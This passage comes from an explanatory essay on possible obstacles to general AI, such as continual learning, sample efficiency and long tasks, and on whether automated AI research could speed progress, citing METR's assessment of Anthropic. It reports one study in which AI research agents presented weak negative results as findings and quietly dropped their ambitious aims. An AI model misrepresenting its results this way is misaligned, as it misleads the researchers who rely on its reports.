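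A more promising approach is to store new knowledge in weights that old knowledge hardly uses. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues tested this on a language model that has a large pool of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. They updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually often. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they trained all the weights on the same facts. However, learning isolated facts is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

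The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model a longer context. Patel pointed out that a model uses far more storage per token for its context than for its weights. Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token in its training data but uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. These figures compare storage space rather than knowledge, since much of what the context holds is redundant, but they suggest why a model answers questions about a chapter better when the chapter is in its context.

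Someone who takes in one token a second for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, gets through about 6.6 million tokens in a year. To remember them all at 320 kilobytes each, the model would need 2.1 terabytes, about 15 times the space its weights occupy. Newer designs need much less per token, and a model can also keep written notes and look them up. But notes contain only what somebody thought to write down, and much of what a new employee learns is hard to put into words.

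Continual learning only partly fits the definition of a blocking problem. Researchers have studied forgetting for more than 35 years, so the problem has not gone unnoticed, but results have improved as resources grew. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that larger pre-trained image networks forget less, and context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to a million or more. Still, nobody has shown a model that becomes as good at a particular job through months of experience as a person does. If continual learning is the obstacle, models' performance in such jobs should keep levelling off, however large their context windows, until they can learn from experience by updating their weights.

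### Learning from few examples

Models also need far more practice than people do. In *Headroom for AI development*, the machine learning researcher John Langford calculates that someone reading 300 words a minute takes in about 6.5 tokens a second. Because people spend much of their lives asleep or away from language, he estimates an average of one token a second, or a billion in about 31 years. By outside guesses, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 times as many tokens.

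Langford considers several ways to explain the gap away:

- **Better text.** Perhaps models simply read worse material. But the latest of Microsoft's Phi models, which rely on carefully selected text, still trained on 10 trillion tokens.
- **Evolution.** Perhaps people inherit most of their language. But the parts of the genome related to the brain hold about 2 billion bits by his estimate, roughly a hundredth of the size of a large language model.
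- **Other senses.** Perhaps sight and touch make up the difference. If they provide a thousand times as much information as language, a person has received a trillion tokens by the age of 31, and the gap shrinks to a factor of ten.

The last answer is a bigger concession than Langford suggests. Ordinary improvements might close a tenfold gap, but probably not a 10,000-fold one, and nobody knows how many tokens would equal a child's view of a kitchen. The genome calculation is stronger, but it rules out only inherited knowledge. A good learning method might need far fewer bits, so the genome could still encode one.

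Sutskever believes that people have such a method. They learn algebra and programming from few examples, though evolution had no reason to prepare them for either. He infers that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". He discounts an example he attributes to LeCun, that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, because they start with eyesight and coordination that evolution refined over millions of years.

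A student learning algebra already has a decade of other experience, so the fairer comparison is with a trained model given a new task, not an untrained network. Trained models can often pick up a new rule from two or three examples in their context, and larger ones have generally been better at this. Models are much worse at learning from so few examples during training, when the rule has to be stored in the weights.

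A larger model doesn't help much with that. The re-fitted Chinchilla formula from an earlier section includes a term for limited data, 2,085/D^0.37, which does not depend on the size of the model. For a billion tokens it is about 0.98, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of

1.82 + 0.98 = 2.80.

The same formula gives Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a loss of 1.97. The larger loss is equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens, compared with seven for Chinchilla. If the formula holds for so little text, no amount of extra computing used to train a larger model would make up the difference.

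However, the formula assumes that a model reads its text about once, as is usual. In September 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They used larger models, repeated the text many times, restrained the weights much more strongly than usual, and averaged several models. They estimated that this method could match the standard one with about a fifth of the data. A fivefold reduction is valuable to a company running short of text, but it is small compared with a 10,000-fold gap.

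Extra computing therefore narrows this gap only slightly, and of the candidate obstacles, learning from few examples comes closest to showing no improvement. This weakness has not held up the field as a whole, because developers could buy, collect or generate more data. It is more likely to block progress where they can't, for example in teaching a robot from demonstrations or adapting a model to one person's habits. The obstacle is serious if general AI depends mainly on such tasks. If it depends instead on mathematics and programming, where computers can produce and check endless exercises, inefficient learning may only raise the cost of development.

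### Reliable action over long periods

LeCun has long argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right and can't recover from a mistake has about an even chance of completing 69 steps.

The same arithmetic can also support optimism. If accuracy per step rises to 99.9 percent, a model has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error. At 99.99 percent, it has the same chance of completing 6,931. An improvement that would barely show on a short test thus lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. A model that corrects 90 percent of its own errors can also work about ten times as long.

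But in 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. The task was simple and needed no planning. The models looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total. Making the models larger did not fix this weakness, but it did let them complete more steps, so more computing power still helped. Letting the models reason before each answer largely fixed it.

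Karpathy's own work provides a clearer case of an obstacle. At OpenAI, as part of a project called Universe, he tried to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The untrained network pressed keys mostly at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. He now thinks the work was far too early. More effort or computing would have achieved little, but agents of this kind began to work once developers could start from a trained language model. That project was missing a single component, which came from people working on language rather than on agents.

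The remaining difficulty looks much less like a blocking problem. METR's time horizons have grown with successive models, whereas a blocking problem should have kept them roughly flat. But the horizons don't show that a model can be trusted alone for weeks, and training on long tasks still suffers from the credit-assignment problem described earlier. Sutskever suggests using a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether it is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece can recognize the mistake before the game ends. But he told Patel that anything possible with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly", so by his account it would save computing rather than remove a barrier.

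### How earlier lists of missing abilities have aged

In 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that deep learning had no obvious way to make logical inferences and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In *Deep Learning* (2018), he found many of these concerns still valid. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had become "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labeled data.

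Hinton had identified a real problem, but solving it did not require replacing backpropagation. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so ordinary text supplies the correct answers without anyone labeling it. Models trained this way can now handle questions about sibling relationships and a great deal of logic, although people still argue over how they do it.

Melanie Mitchell's complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) has held up better. She wrote that deep learning systems fail unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, because they often learn shortcuts that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Sutskever made much the same point in 2025.

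Carla Zoe Cremer collected a much longer list by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, including computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists, about what deep learning lacked. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), which she wrote with Whittlestone, lists 34 limitations that kept deep learning from having the abilities an average adult needs for economically useful work. The table sorts them by what the leading models could do in autumn 2026. "Overcome" means that the models roughly match an average adult at the ability as the list defines it. The borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

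| Status | Limitations |
|---|---|
| Largely overcome (8) | Grammar, reading comprehension, visual question answering, mathematical reasoning, common sense, concept formation, analogical reasoning, variable binding (attaching symbols to learned concepts) |
| Reduced (19) | Causal reasoning, learning how to learn, automatic design of networks, breaking tasks into parts, generalization across domains, abstract representation, separating a scene into its components, object permanence, estimating uncertainty, positing unobserved causes, reinterpreting old data, forming theories, flexible memory, interpretability, self-directed exploration, coping with irregular environments, following newly given rules, learning in simulation, adapting decisions to context |
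| Standing (6) | Continual learning, learning from constantly changing data, learning from small amounts of data, learning where data is scarce, adding abilities without disproportionate data and computing, choosing measures of success that capture what people want |
| Cannot be tested (1) | Conscious perception |

Reasonable people would place several entries differently, and some overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms. Still, the abilities in the top row concern what a model can do with a problem it is given, while five of the six remaining obstacles concern how it learns. Developers have made models far more capable mostly by giving them more to learn from, and have made much less progress on getting them to learn from less.

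The experts were describing the methods of 2019, so later progress doesn't prove them wrong. But it counts against those who thought such limitations required a completely different approach, because developers overcame the eight limitations in the top row with neural networks still trained by backpropagation.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried to identify which advances would unlock others. They guessed that symbol-like representations would lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning, and that flexible memory would lead to continual learning. Language models acquired grammar and mathematics without anyone building symbols into them, though they may have learned something equivalent. Long contexts and notes have improved their memory, but so far only partly substitute for continual learning. The researchers proposed these links themselves and called them preliminary, but the mixed results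 show how hard it is to tell which missing ability is holding back the rest.

### What two collapsing benchmarks show

Some tests were designed to be hard for the methods that had solved earlier ones. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the transformation that all the pairs share, and applies it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to about 95 percent in September 2026.

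FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. But even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a perfect solver would have scored about 58 percent, so flawed problems can't explain most of the rise.

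These results are strong evidence that current methods can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and solve hard mathematical problems. Either a 3 percent score was not a sign of a blocking problem in 2025, or developers solved that problem within about 16 months.

They are much weaker evidence about the three candidates. Both tests give the solver everything it needs at the start and finish within a single session, so a model can get a perfect score without remembering anything the next day. The scores also don't reflect how much the model practiced beforehand. Sutskever suspects that companies, perhaps unintentionally, design training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compares the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He compares people to a student who does nearly as well after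 100 hours. Their scores may be the same, but he expects the second student to have the better career.

Success on a benchmark can show that models are able to acquire a particular ability without showing that they acquired it through the kind of learning people hoped to measure. A better test of Sutskever's claim would give models and people the same small amount of practice at a new task, test both, and then test them again after several weeks of work.

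### Does it matter how the brain learns?

The human brain can do all three disputed things, so some people look to it for evidence about whether a breakthrough is missing. In *Brains and backprop* (2018), Jacob Lagerros asked whether human-level AI needs a "secret sauce" or only better engineering of existing methods. He proposed that finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation might settle the question.

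If the brain uses backpropagation, he argued, evolution and researchers have found the same solution, and deep learning is probably on the right track. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but the brain uses something else, a better method probably exists and human-level AI is farther away. If evolution could never have produced backpropagation, we can learn little from the comparison, just as we can learn little about cars from the absence of animals with wheels.

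Neuroscientists have objected since the 1980s that the brain can't work this way. Lagerros summarizes four objections and Hinton's replies:

- **The brain rarely receives correct answers.** It could learn by predicting its own input. Someone who reads "She scromed him with the frying pan" can guess from context what the invented verb means.
- **Neurons send all-or-nothing pulses.** The average rate of the pulses can carry a graded value, and the randomness may even reduce overfitting.
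- **One neuron can't carry both a signal and an error.** Its activity could represent the signal, and the rate at which that activity changes could represent the error.
- **Connections run one way.** Backpropagation sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, and the brain has no such matching return paths.

Hinton found the last objection so serious that he abandoned the idea for a decade. He returned to it after Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the return paths needn't match the forward ones. In the earlier exclusive-or network, hidden unit B has a weight of −0.5 to the output, so the error returns to B multiplied by −0.5. Lillicrap's method multiplies it by a fixed random number instead. If that number is positive, B at first changes in the wrong direction. As training continues, though, the forward weights tend to align with the random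 ones, and the errors become useful. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The method therefore answers the objection in principle but doesn't yet explain how a large brain could learn.

Readers of Lagerros's essay questioned whether backpropagation was the right thing to ask about. One pointed out that it is just an efficient way to compute gradients, so what matters is whether the brain follows gradients at all. Another thought that innate structure might matter more than the learning rule, since children seem to master grammar from too few sentences to work it out from nothing. In that case, AI could still lack something essential even if the brain uses backpropagation.

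As one reader recalled it, Paul Christiano thought that superintelligence was plausibly zero or one theoretical insights away, and that the field had not had a nontrivial insight since the 1980s. In his own comment, Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly reach the state of the art in about three years. His view is useful for thinking about the next obstacle. By his standard, better starting weights and residual connections were tricks rather than insights, but very deep networks didn't train well until somebody found such tricks.

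The strongest evidence from the brain is how little experience it needs. It has roughly 100 trillion connections, which is 100,000 for every token of language that, by Langford's count, a person receives in 31 years. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. The brain may therefore make up for scarce experience with its size, which present training methods allow only to a limited extent. This is a good reason to think a more efficient learning method exists. But general AI may not have to wait for one, since language models have already matched people at many of the abilities on Cremer's list while learning far less efficiently.

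## Could automated research remove such an obstacle faster?

Finding a good way to train neural networks took decades, but few people were working on them for most of that time, and one experiment could occupy their computer for days. AI may still lack a better way of learning, and developers now hope to hand much of the search for one to AI systems, which they can copy by the thousand. The next search could be far shorter than the last if the field mainly lacked people to think of ideas and try them. But if the main shortage was computing power, a thousand extra researchers would have spent much of their time waiting for the same computers.

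### How fast software improves

Software progress occurs when better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 and 10²³ FLOP in 2026, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 then gets a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods.

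The published estimates reviewed in Epoch AI's newsletter range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Repeating a $100 million training run a year later would cost $91 million at the low end of that range and about $330,000 at the high end. The newsletter's author guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The estimates vary so much because researchers have to compare models that reached similar scores at different times, and companies often don't disclose the training compute. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. An estimate based on that pair alone would be five-fold progress every month, or about 244 million-fold in a year, which is absurd.

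Software can also progress rapidly without researchers finding many new ideas. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. The newsletter's author suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by larger models. One small model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute by learning from the larger model's answers, but this method requires someone to train the larger model first.

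### When research speeds itself up

Economists describe how research improves efficiency with a number r, called the returns to research. Each time developers double their total research to date, training becomes 2^r times as efficient.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling their efficiency lets them do twice as much research each month. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much new research as the last one. The AI systems now work twice as fast, so they finish it in 0.71 times the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three take:

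| Returns to research, r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

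AI systems don't yet do all the research, so a calculation about the present must also include how much they help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that training efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. The researchers estimated the actual gain from engineers' reports of their own productivity. It was about 9 percent per point, so 4.5 points would raise research productivity by only about half.

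They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. Different estimates of past growth could reverse that conclusion. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, as the newsletter's author guesses, while research inputs only tripled, r is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. But research inputs have probably been growing faster than that too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

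### The dispute over computing power

These calculations assume that research produced all of the measured progress, but some of it may come from training larger models. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a developer who adopted the transformer and then invented nothing would still appear to make about 1.8-fold software progress a year, measured against the LSTM. That apparent progress would stop if training compute stopped growing, however many automated researchers the developer used.

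For this reason, the Epoch AI newsletter leans against a runaway acceleration, but it gives about a 15 percent chance to software progress of 100,000-fold in one year. AI researchers might find methods that work much better without more training compute, or they might keep improving the data, where scale may matter less. The newsletter raises the question of why people haven't already found such methods if they are easy to find. The history of starting weights offers one answer, since the rule for setting them was easy to derive but people took decades to adopt it.

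Experiments need computing power as well. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". One formula that people use for this makes progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With a hundred times as much labor and the same compute, progress would be about 13 times as fast. Even this may be too high, because in the formula, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If some ideas can only be tested in large runs, the gain from extra labor eventually levels off. Economists have tried to estimate how far labor can replace compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

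If AI helps with only some parts of research, progress could also speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. However good the AI becomes, the total stays above 50 until someone improves the first part. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that people could not review code as fast as its models wrote it.

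### Improving a known method or finding an unknown one

The search for new ideas might be the part of research that AI can't improve. A researcher making an existing training program faster has a working method and a number to improve, but discovering that the program's starting weights are wrong means working without being told which number matters or what to change.

Most of the striking results concern the first job. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a neural network. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's best model averaged a speedup of about threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. The essay also cites CORE-Bench, in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. The success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Both abilities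 save researchers a lot of time, but the model is given the method in the first test and the answer in the second.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test the second job. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 in model credits, and GPUs for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

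The agents proposed sensible ideas, many of them close to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they finished with more than half their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats. A researcher in 1990 would have made much the same mistake by training one ten-layer network, seeing it fail and announcing that depth doesn't help.

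The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The original authors had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, though repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. The result is good evidence of what those models lacked in summer 2026, but it doesn't tell us much about how long the weakness will last.

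Anthropic's measure covers both jobs. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. It used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure measures who runs a project, so it could reach 100 percent through routine improvements alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

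There is only limited evidence that an improved system is also better at making the next improvement. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, describes a program called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of a research agent. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving agents. The overview also reports that on another test, AI4AI-Bench, most agents never changed the core learning algorithm. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) found some systems that had improved how they produce updates, but only in limited settings, and found no reliable acceleration.

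### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress when METR began to examine the company's internal data in August 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR instead concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

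The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The trend also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

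METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup, mostly by assisting people. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But training compute is only part of the compute a laboratory uses, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's guess is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. By the formula above, doubling the pace with labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor. If research compute doubles too, twice as much labor is enough. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for research compute brings AI's share below half. His argument depends on how much Anthropic's research compute actually grew, but he is right that the effects of AI and research compute are easy to confuse.

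Anthropic staff's own estimates are inconclusive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. If all research labor became 12 times as productive, progress would be almost four times as fast by the same formula, about double METR's estimate. Either the staff overrate the model's help or it mostly helps with work that wasn't holding up progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

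Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

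METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the findings that, on a simple extrapolation, fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that finding new methods will speed up along with refining old ones. The index can't confirm this, because it measures how well models perform on tests, not which kind of work improved them.

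### A search for better starting weights in 1990

Better starting weights were a simple solution, which makes them a useful test of what automated researchers could have done. A hypothetical laboratory in 1990 has LeCun's 7,291 images of digits, 100 workstations, and software that can design and run experiments by itself. The software trains a plain network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and about 117,000 weights.

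One run takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, at six operations per weight for each image and 23 passes through the images. A workstation performing ten million operations a second would finish in a little over three hours, though this is optimistic, since LeCun's own run was much slower. Suppose the software can vary 20 features of the design, with four alternatives for each, and tests every design with four learning rates and five random starts.

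| What the search varies | Training runs | Time on 100 workstations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the starting weights, with ten values | 200 | 7 hours |
| Any one of the 20 features | 1,600 | 2 days |
| Any two features together | 60,800 | 12 weeks |
| Any three features together | 1.5 million | more than 5 years |

Computing power would not have prevented the first two searches. Even on machines ten times slower, the second would have taken about three weeks.

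The harder part would have been choosing what to measure. A laboratory trying to misread as few digits as possible would have had little reason to try ten layers, since LeCun's network worked with three. It might not have noticed the benefit in shallower networks either. Glorot and Bengio's rule lowered the error on MNIST by 0.12 percentage points, which on LeCun's test of 2,007 digits would be two or three digits, too few to distinguish from luck. The goal would have had to be getting a very deep network to fit its training images at all. Someone had to judge that goal worthwhile when deep networks had no practical advantage, and Kirgis's agents lacked that kind of judgement.

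Some later remedies would also have been harder to find by search. The momentum experiments of 2013 needed a combination of suitable starting weights, strong momentum and a schedule for raising the momentum gradually. Even a clever program that didn't try every combination would have had to work out from failed runs which ones were promising.

Automated researchers could have removed the obstacle of bad starting weights decades early, but that would not have brought AlexNet forward to the early 1990s. Computers were still far too slow for networks of that size, and ImageNet's photographs did not yet exist, so most people would have seen no benefit for years.

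Developers today have far more computing power, but how much it helps depends on how large an experiment a new idea needs. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a company can run a billion tests of 10¹⁷ FLOP each. If the missing method shows its advantage only at 10²³ FLOP, the company can run only a thousand tests of that size. Better automated researchers could choose those tests more wisely, but they would need more chips to run more of them.
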